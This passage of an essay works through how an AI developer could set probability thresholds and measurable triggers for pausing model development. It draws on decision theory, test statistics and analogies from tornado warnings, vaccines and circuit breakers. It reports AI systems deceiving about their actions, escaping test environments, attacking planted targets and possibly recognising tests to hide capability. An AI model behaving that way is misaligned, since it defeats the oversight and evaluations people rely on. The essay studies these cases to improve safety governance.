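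The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used a series of fallback arguments. Any tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have left signs of damage. If they could shed their charge, the fast-growing ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Arguments like these can be very reassuring, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small.

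Kent also found an answer to Rudner's question about the first atomic explosion. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, suspected Compton had made the number up. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

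### Choosing by the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a decision-maker could choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule, called maximin, is far too cautious for daily life, since it would forbid crossing a road to collect a prize. Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends it only under conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls.

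| Gardiner's condition | Does a decision to pause AI work meet it? |
|---|---|
| Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities | Mostly: estimates differ widely, though few forecasters claim to know nothing |
| They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Yes for stopping one agent, doubtful for a pause that delays cures |
| The other options could have unacceptable results | Yes for going on, but a weak pause could have the same results |
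| The feared outcomes are realistic | Yes if someone can describe a plausible route to them |

The third condition causes the most trouble. If a pause only halves the risk, the catastrophe can still happen, so the worst outcome of pausing is the catastrophe plus the $2 billion cost of the pause. Taken literally, maximin would then require the developer to continue. It supports pausing only when the pause practically rules out the catastrophe, as ending a dangerous test might.

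*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2007) proposes a looser rule. Under this rule, regulators should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they can't assign reliable probabilities, and should consider paying for a margin of safety, much as people pay for insurance. The size of the margin should depend on its cost and on any new dangers it creates. A developer could follow this advice by calculating p* and pausing at, say, half that level.

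Buchak (2013), in *Risk and Rationality*, offers a way to calculate the margin. She argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In one version of her theory, the person squares the probability of avoiding the worst outcome. A 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe then counts as about 98 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk counts roughly double. In the running case, this lowers the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.2 per cent. Cubing the probability instead lowers it to about 0.13 per cent.

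This seems a better guide than maximin because it lets a cautious person give up something for safety without giving up everything. It also shows that ordinary caution changes the threshold far less than raising the loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion does.

### Precaution has its own risks

Sunstein is also a leading critic of precaution, and argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from harmful medicines but also keeps good medicines from people who need them. Similarly, people who apply precaution only to AI's worst risks can demand a pause until AI is proved safe, while people who apply it only to the next pandemic can demand that development continue until pausing is proved safe.

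Any rule that considers the dangers of AI but ignores the dangers of delay therefore fails. The break-even formula still works because C can include deaths from delayed cures and exposure to other threats. But the developer must be equally sceptical of estimates of both dangers. If it corrects a safety report for possible mistakes, it should also correct an estimate that a pause is harmless.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) raises a different difficulty, that efforts to avert several catastrophes draw on the same money. Suppose people would give up half their consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and averting each would cost them 37.5 per cent. Suppose also that doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter. Averting one catastrophe is then worthwhile, but averting both is worse than averting only one. Once the first is averted, people can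 expect a richer future, so in the model they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second.

A society therefore can't judge very expensive precautions one at a time. A year-long worldwide halt might have to compete for money with preparations for pandemics or nuclear war. But a $2 billion pause makes almost no difference to what a country as rich as the United States can spend on other dangers. Competition for skilled people may matter more if the pause takes safety researchers away from a more serious problem.

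### Pascal's mugging

In the puzzle philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. You don't believe it, but if the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny probability of getting it gives the offer an expected value greater than the wallet's. Critics say the case for pausing works the same way. Counting a trillion future lives lowered the threshold for a two-week pause to 1 in 2.5 billion, and a developer who used that number would have to stop whenever anyone described a disaster that nobody could quite rule out.

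Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the natural response, ignoring very small probabilities, means refusing some swaps that look sensible. Suppose someone holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life, and is offered a ticket worth ten times as many years with a 0.1 per cent lower chance of paying out. The swap looks sensible, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after 10,000 swaps, the holder has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting anything, and further swaps can make the chance as small as we like.

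A person who accepts every swap will end up trading a good life for a tiny chance of a huge prize. A person who stops at some point must refuse a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. The only other option is to deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept. The paradox is a good reason to distrust thresholds that rely on a trillion future lives, but it doesn't show which probabilities a developer should ignore.

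Many decisions about AI don't depend on the answer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the mugging objection by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A 5 per cent risk is comparable to dangers that doctors treat every day. The threshold in the running case was 0.4 per cent, even without counting future generations.

Ord and colleagues add that a disaster needs a plausible mechanism. We can imagine dropping a pencil saving the world as easily as destroying it, so the two possibilities cancel out. An agent that has already broken out of a test environment is different, because its behaviour makes leaving it alone more likely to cause harm than to improve safety.

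The objection is strongest for small stops. If stopping one agent costs $1,000 and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, p* is 1 in 500 million, and nobody can estimate a probability that small. The developer would do better to base that threshold on ordinary harms. If the agent might do $1 million of damage by stealing data, p* is 0.2 per cent, which is large enough to check against past incidents.

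Dismissing every one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe would still be unsafe, because a company that did a million independent runs, each with that risk, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Fat tails

The size of the loss may be as uncertain as its probability. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely. These losses then add $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on to the expected loss, for a total of about $11 billion. If each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely, every step adds another $10 billion and the total has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when its probabilities shrink this slowly.

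Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails arise when people learn about an extreme danger from limited evidence. In his model, each further loss of consumption also does more harm as consumption approaches zero. The expected harm can then be infinite, and society should pay almost anything to avoid it. In the pause formula, an infinite loss L makes the threshold p* zero.

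Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the result depends on extreme assumptions. It assumes people would give up nearly everything to avoid even a minute chance of total ruin, but they don't behave that way about asteroids. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, pointed out that the infinity disappears once we limit how bad a catastrophe can be. That limit may then matter more than the shape of the tail.

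The critics are right that an infinite expected loss can't be used to set a threshold. If a pause leaves any of the risk in place, the expected loss is infinite with or without it, and the formula can't rank the two options. But Weitzman's warning still applies to finite losses. If a catastrophe is equally likely to cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, the developer should use the average, $50.5 trillion. That gives a threshold of about 0.008 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of what it would be using the smaller loss alone.

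### Acting before the evidence is in

Better evidence would narrow all these disagreements, but it may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their dangers builds up slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. A developer that pauses only when it has conclusive proof of danger is in effect using a threshold close to 100 per cent.

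One way to act on incomplete evidence is to expand a technology in steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that doesn't know how much a company has learned about the dangers of its technology, or how far the company's interests differ from society's. In the model, people learn about those dangers both by using the technology and by waiting.

The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It forbids the company to go faster, but lets it go slower without penalty. As evidence arrives, the regulator adjusts how fast the limit rises. For example, it might allow a new model 1,000 users in the first month and 10,000 in the second. If there is a serious incident, the limit stops rising, which amounts to a pause in expansion.

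Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the company privately knows, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. In their model, the company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so if it prefers to go slower than the limit, its caution benefits everyone else. When the technology can expand only in a finite number of steps, the limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

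The result doesn't remove the need to estimate p, because the regulator has to start with a probability that the technology is dangerous and must know how much good or harm it would do at each scale. If that starting probability is ten times too low, the speed limit will probably be too loose until the evidence corrects it. The model also has only one company, which always obeys the limit and knows at least as much as the regulator. In practice, the regulator would have to decide beforehand which incidents or test results should stop the limit from rising.

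## Turning a risk level into a measurable trigger

A developer can't directly measure the probability of catastrophe, p, so it has to decide beforehand which test scores, break-ins or other measurable signs would mean that p has probably passed the threshold p*, here 0.4 per cent.

### What a developer can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three possible measures: the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and an estimate of the risk itself.

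Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need closer inspection.

Capabilities are a better guide, since a model that can't find flaws in well-protected software is unlikely to bring down a power grid. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society can defend itself.

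A risk estimate accounts for all of this, and other industries often base decisions on such estimates. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to aircraft engineers' long records of how often parts fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Once a company has chosen its level, it may be tempted to produce low risk estimates instead of raising the level, which is another reason for outsiders to check the estimates.

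Developers have since paused in response to incidents and failed safeguards too. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the network failure described earlier, according to IT之家. An incident is strong evidence because it happens outside a test, but by then some of the harm has already happened, and the first serious incident could be the catastrophe itself. A failed safeguard can give an earlier warning if someone notices it.

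A model's behaviour in tests can also be a reason to stop. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more willing to go ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision. A capability threshold could have missed this problem, which lay in the model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

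| Indicator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Reveals little about what the model can do |
| Capability | Finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Leaves out who would misuse the model and how good the defences are |
| Behaviour in tests | Deceiving users about its actions | The model may behave differently outside tests |
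| Failed safeguard | Reaching the internet through a configuration error | Someone has to notice the failure |
| Incident | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some harm has already happened |
| Risk estimate | A 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe | Nobody can check the estimate against experience |

A developer should probably use several of these at once, because they fail in different ways. They also affect one another. If a safeguard that contains a model turns out to be weak, the developer should lower the capability threshold, since the same capability now carries more risk.

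### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues suggest building a risk model to get from a level of risk to a capability. The risk model sets out the steps between something an AI system can do and the harm that might follow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups would try to make a biological weapon with the help of a newly released model. Each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, and 5 per cent of successes would lead to a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is then about 10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. If p* is 0.4 per cent, the developer should hold the model back. A weaker model that gave each group a 0.5 per cent chance of success would create a risk of 0.25 per cent, which is low enough to release it.

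The risk reaches 0.4 per cent when each group's chance of success is 0.8 per cent, so the capability threshold should be set at 0.8 per cent. Testers can't measure that chance directly, but they can measure how much the model helps beginners with the difficult steps. If new safeguards stopped nine groups out of ten from getting any help, the threshold would rise to 8 per cent, so a capability threshold makes sense only for a particular set of safeguards.

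Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and ignored how likely that was. This tends to make thresholds too strict. In the example, a company that considered only whether a weapon was possible would hold back the weaker model too.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still describes its thresholds in words. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it sets its thresholds where the risk of such harm rises by a "meaningful" amount. The break-even formula could make these thresholds more precise. For example, if a pause costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a $200 billion loss, p* is 2 per cent.

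OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance. A model that scores above that level may have reached a capability threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders then reviews all the evidence to decide whether it has. They can also ask for more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines capabilities and risk in a similar way. Developers who follow it define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this code and a similar Californian law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal models that might get around human oversight. A developer also needs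 an earlier trigger, because a model can do harm during training.

### How a test result changes the probability

Even a good test can only change the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. The size of the change depends on the estimate before the test.

Suppose that 1 in 100 systems like the one under test would cause a catastrophe if work continued. The developer's estimate before seeing the test result, called the prior probability, is therefore 1 per cent. The test flags 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones.

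Out of 1,000 such systems, 10 are dangerous and 990 are safe. The test flags 9 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the safe ones, 108 in total. If a system is flagged, the probability that it is dangerous is 9/108, or 8.3 per cent. Of the 892 systems that pass, 1 is dangerous, so the probability for a system that passes falls to 0.11 per cent. These posterior probabilities, the estimates after the test result is known, are the ones to compare with p*.

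| | Probability of catastrophe | If p* is 0.4% | If p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the test** | 1% | Pause | Pause |
| **After an alarm** | 8.3% | Pause | Pause |
| **After silence** | 0.11% | Go on | Pause |

At a threshold of 0.4 per cent, the developer should pause if the test raises an alarm and continue otherwise. At 0.1 per cent, it should pause whatever the result, so running this test once can't help it decide. The developer needs a better test, or a second one that would miss different dangers. If neither of two tests raised an alarm and their mistakes were independent, the probability would fall to 0.012 per cent.

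In the running case, pausing is right at every alarm, even though 11 of every 12 are false. A pause costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a $1 trillion loss, so 12 pauses cost $24 billion, while the one that meets a real danger averts $500 billion of expected loss. This calculation leaves out how so many false alarms may affect the people who have to respond to them, which could make later pauses harder to carry out.

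The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds of danger are 1 to 99. An alarm is nine times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so it multiplies the odds by 9, making them 1 to 11. No alarm is nine times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, so it divides the prior odds by 9, making them 1 to 891.

With a threshold of 0.4 per cent, this test can change the decision only if the prior is between about 0.045 and 3.5 per cent. This corresponds to the middle range in which Pauker and Kassirer would have a doctor order a test. Two developers could therefore see the same alarm and rightly make opposite decisions, if one had good reason to think before the test that its system was 100 times safer. A pause trigger should specify the prior as well as the test result, or managers can argue about the prior after the alarm has sounded.

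### How many clean tests are enough

In many safety tests, evaluators send a model hundreds of harmful requests and count how often it complies, so the result is a rate rather than a single alarm. Kaur works out how much reassurance a developer can take from a test in which the model never complies.

Under the release rule described earlier, the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The clean result therefore has to multiply the prior odds by no more than

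1/(loss ratio × prior odds)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, this is 1/100. A higher loss ratio or higher prior odds that the system is dangerous make it smaller, so the clean result has to provide stronger evidence.

To work out how many tests this requires, Kaur compares an unsafe model with an acceptable one that does harm half as often. Suppose the unsafe model complies with 1 harmful request in 100 and the acceptable one with 1 in 200. Their chances of passing a single test are 99 and 99.5 per cent, so each pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, a reduction of about 0.5 per cent. It takes 915 passes in a row to bring the odds down to 1 in 100.

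Rarer harms need far more tests. The table also shows how often an unsafe model would pass the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 questions.

| How often the unsafe model does harm | Clean tests needed | Chance that it passes 2,100 tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 81% |

Existing tests can rule out common failures but not rare ones, and one rare failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model that does serious harm once in 10,000 harmful requests would probably pass every public test, but if millions of people use it, such harm could happen often.

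These numbers assume even prior odds. With the running case's loss ratio of 249, a developer already 99 per cent sure its model was acceptable would need only 184 clean tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and about 18,400 at 1 in 10,000. That is a fifth of the testing needed at even odds, but the reduction comes entirely from the developer's initial confidence, which may be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that an acceptable model still does harm half as often as an unsafe one. If an acceptable model never did harm, about half as many tests would be enough, because a clean record would distinguish the two more clearly.

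The assumption that the tests are independent is more doubtful. Evaluators often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request comes in 25 versions and the answers are only slightly correlated, 2,100 tests provide about as much information as 620 independent ones.

The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real questions from users and found clear differences. Criminals ask different questions from ordinary users, so this doesn't prove the tests are unrealistic. Checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and nobody has published one.

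Using tests that better distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones reduces the number of tests needed far more than lengthening the list of requests does. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an expert spends a whole campaign trying to make a model do harm, and succeeds with 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. Three failed campaigns then provide enough evidence for a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, as long as each starts afresh with a different expert. If the campaign also succeeded with 85 per cent of acceptable models, each failure would provide much less evidence, and the developer would need 12 failed campaigns.

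### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations break down if a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Suppose dangerous systems recognise the earlier alarm test half the time and avoid setting it off. The test then catches 45 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 systems, an average of 5.5 dangerous ones pass, along with the same 891 safe ones, so the probability that a system that passes is dangerous rises from 0.11 per cent to 0.61 per cent. This exceeds a threshold of 0.4 per cent, so passing the test no longer justifies continuing.

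More tests of the same kind may not help. If a model decides once that it is under evaluation and then behaves well throughout, its answers all depend on that one decision, so a thousand clean answers could provide little more evidence than one.

Kaur recommends checking a test on a model known to have the dangerous capability. If the test detects the capability in 90 per cent of attempts, a clean result from a new model is evidence that the new model lacks it. But the new model may be better at recognising tests than the model used for the check, in which case the test's detection rate for the new model would be lower than 90 per cent.

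OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test run after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, which could mean either that it is well behaved or that it recognised the trap.

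OpenAI's framework offers two ways to deal with a model that may be hiding what it can do. Evaluators can find a test that overcomes the problem, or they can assume the model is as capable as it might plausibly be. Under the second method, if a model scores 60 out of 100 and could be hiding another 20 points, they should compare 80 with the threshold. This method is safer when nobody knows why a score is low, though it will cause more unnecessary pauses.

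### Leaving a margin for delay

A trigger set at the dangerous level will fire too late, because AI systems keep improving while people test them and decide what to do. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and testing plus the decision takes four months. A model that reaches the dangerous level today will be twice as capable by the time the pause begins. The trigger must be set at half the dangerous level for the pause to begin when the capability reaches the dangerous level.

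If the delay is t months and the doubling time is d months, the developer should set the trigger at 2^(−t/d) times the dangerous level.

| Delay before the pause begins | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% of the dangerous level | 92% |
| 4 months | 50% | 71% |
| 8 months | 25% | 50% |

The delay should include the gap between tests. If a developer tests every two months, a model could cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. With four more months for testing and the decision, the total delay is six months, and the trigger should be at 35 per cent of the dangerous level. If the tests might also measure only four fifths of the model's true capability, the trigger should be at 28 per cent.

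Four months is a realistic doubling time for at least one measure, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). But METR, which developed the measure, considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by spring 2026. A model that can complete tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. A developer should therefore measure how fast the particular capability in its trigger is growing and use the fastest plausible rate.

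A developer needs an earlier milestone as a warning for many dangerous capabilities, because they can't be measured on a scale that can be halved. For example, a model either can or can't break into many well-protected systems without help. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026, and by 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the next level. A developer that began preparing at High would have had about six months to finish.

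Company frameworks allow for some delay. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and wants extra protection for models it expects to become Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches its critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level.

One of OpenAI's definitions shows how an indicator can come too late to trigger a pause. It defines a model as Critical for self-improvement if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. Because the second test can only confirm the danger after it has arrived, a timely pause would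 have to rely on the first.

Nuclear reactor designers deal with the same problem when they choose a trip setting, the point at which a reactor shuts itself down. They start from a safety limit, then subtract an allowance for instrument errors and another for how far conditions could worsen before the shutdown takes effect. Suppose the limit is 120 per cent of normal power, the instruments can read 3 points too low, and power can rise by 5 points while the control rods move in. The trip setting should then be no higher than 112 per cent. American regulations require settings that correct a problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.

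A reactor that trips at 112 per cent of full power will sometimes shut down when its power would have peaked harmlessly at 115. Operators accept these unnecessary shutdowns because the alternative is to rely on instruments being exactly right and control rods moving instantly. AI developers need a proportionally larger margin because they know much less about where the dangerous level is, and because their committees take weeks or months to act, while a reactor's automatic switch takes seconds.

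The best way to reduce the margin is to shorten the delay. A developer that decides in one month instead of four can set the trigger at 84 per cent of the dangerous level instead of 50 per cent, and will pause harmless work far less often. It could also stop the riskiest work first and finish testing afterwards.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and expert advice, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The results were preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

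OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limits on the model's access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. By 18 August some training and testing had moved to the new system, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

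The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

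If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls. However, the later confirmation doesn't prove that the standard is good. A developer that pauses whenever it can't rule out a danger should expect many of the models it pauses to turn out not to be dangerous, just as 11 of the 12 alarms were false.

The standard lowers the threshold by changing what the developer has to prove. Suppose "proved" means 95 per cent certain. A developer that pauses only when it has proved that a model is Critical has a threshold of 95 per cent. One that pauses unless it has proved that the model is not Critical has a threshold of 5 per cent. If the evidence suggests a 30 per cent chance that the model is Critical, the first developer continues and the second pauses.

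The break-even formula supports the second developer in the running case. If one Critical model in ten would cause a catastrophe, the threshold is the 4 per cent chance calculated earlier for dangerous models, so the developer should pause unless it is 96 per cent certain that the model isn't Critical. Requiring proof of danger would make sense only if a pause were far more costly or far less effective.

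Requiring developers to pause until they can show that a model is safe enough also gives them a better reason to test. A company that is allowed to continue until someone proves a danger has little to gain from looking for one, while a company that has to pause will want good tests quickly. It may also be tempted to design tests that the model will pass, so outsiders should be able to examine them.

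Other industries already use safety cases to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release. But OpenAI concedes in its post on safety cases that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexities.

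The main weakness of the Astra decision is that OpenAI never stated how certain it would have to be to rule a danger out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, had already complained that the company set no level of assurance and so committed itself to little. Taken literally, a requirement to rule out danger would stop all work forever, since nobody can be completely certain that a model is harmless. Anthropic has acknowledged that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably unachievable, and suggests that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A developer could compare that limit with p*.

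How certain a developer must be before pausing should also depend on what it would stop. OpenAI mostly paused work that lacked the new controls, which cost less than abandoning Astra would have. If a partial pause costs $200 million instead of $2 billion and still halves the risk, p* falls from 0.4 to 0.04 per cent, and much weaker evidence is enough to justify the pause.

*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards in those tests, so the escapes don't show how often its normal protections would fail. But they show that containment was weaker than OpenAI had assumed, which added to the case for caution because OpenAI was about to rely on containment for a more capable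 model.

Tests alone may not be enough for a developer that has to rule out a rare harm. If it needs 92,097 clean results and has only 2,100 questions, running the same questions again won't help. It would have to use more revealing tests or make the harm less likely, for example by cutting off the model's internet access.

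## False alarms, stopping and restarting

In the earlier example, pausing was worthwhile even though 11 of every 12 alarms were false. This holds only if staff respond to the hundredth alarm as quickly as to the first. If they learn to ignore alarms, a low threshold could leave everyone less safe than a high one.

The made-up monitor in the first section caught 6 of 10 dangerous runs at its high threshold and 9 of 10 at its low one. If staff act on every alarm at the high threshold, the low threshold still stops more dangerous runs unless they ignore over a third of its alarms. Nobody has published how often staff at AI developers ignore alarms, but researchers have looked for the same behavior in other fields.

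### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with higher and lower false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people where the rate was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the rate, roughly a typical difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

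Simmons and Sutter also found that this harm was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Later surveys found a weaker effect, or none. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Most residents had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong, and the actual share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter. Missed tornadoes can also damage trust, so a higher threshold doesn't necessarily protect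 that trust.

Surveys record what people say they do, which is weaker evidence than death counts, but death counts don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. False alarms probably do make people ignore later warnings, to a moderate degree. If they led staff to ignore a fifth of the alarms at the low threshold, the made-up monitor would still stop about 7 out of 10 dangerous runs, compared with 6 at the high threshold.

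Staff at an AI company could tire of alarms faster than households do, because they may see several a day. Anthropic's reviewers have already dismissed correct flags as false. But a company can keep fatigue from affecting the first stop by making it automatic. People then only have to decide whether to restart.

### Ten days without a vaccine

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women had developed a rare type of blood clot after vaccination, and one had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was below one in a million.

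The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these worse. Ten days later they had found 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses. They let vaccination resume with a warning because they expected the vaccine to prevent far more deaths than it caused.

Evidence on how the pause affected public trust is mixed. In polling by YouGov for The Economist, the share of Americans who considered the paused vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 per cent. But in KFF's *COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* for April 2021, 64 per cent of adults had received a Covid vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, up from 61 per cent in March. Daily vaccinations did start to fall in mid-April, though by then many of the keenest people had already had their first dose. The pause clearly hurt confidence in the paused vaccine but may have done little harm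 to vaccination overall.

The vaccine did cause the clots, so the alarm wasn't false, and regulators restricted the vaccine's use a year later. They had let vaccinations resume because the risk was small and doctors knew how to handle it. An AI developer could restart on similar grounds, but it would find the risk much harder to measure than the agencies did, since they could count clots among millions of doses. Americans who no longer wanted this vaccine could also choose one of two others, while customers of a paused AI company might turn to a rival whose model has the same fault.

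### A halt that traders saw coming

At the start of January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5 per cent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the markets for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. It hit both again on 7 January, after less than 15 minutes of actual trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

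The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". As prices neared the limit, some investors sold early because they feared they soon wouldn't be able to, and their selling pushed the index towards the limit faster. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) produces the same effect in a mathematical model, in which simply having a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach its limit.

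It is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, and Chinese shares fell much further later in January, after the rule had ended. The small gap between the two limits probably made things worse, because when traders came back from the 15-minute halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would shut the market. In the United States, the first two limits are 7 and 13 per cent. American shares hit the first on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second.

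A share price can fall because people expect a trading halt. Expecting a pause doesn't make a training run itself more dangerous, but it might lead researchers to hurry to start a large experiment or to stop reporting odd results. If a company pauses all training after any three short stops in a month, every team has a reason after the second to keep quiet about the next problem. The decision to begin a long pause should therefore depend on what reviewers find, and never on the number of short stops.

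### A short stop first, a long pause after review

The best way to keep a low threshold practical is to have it trigger a short stop that causes little disruption, and to begin a long pause only after a review.

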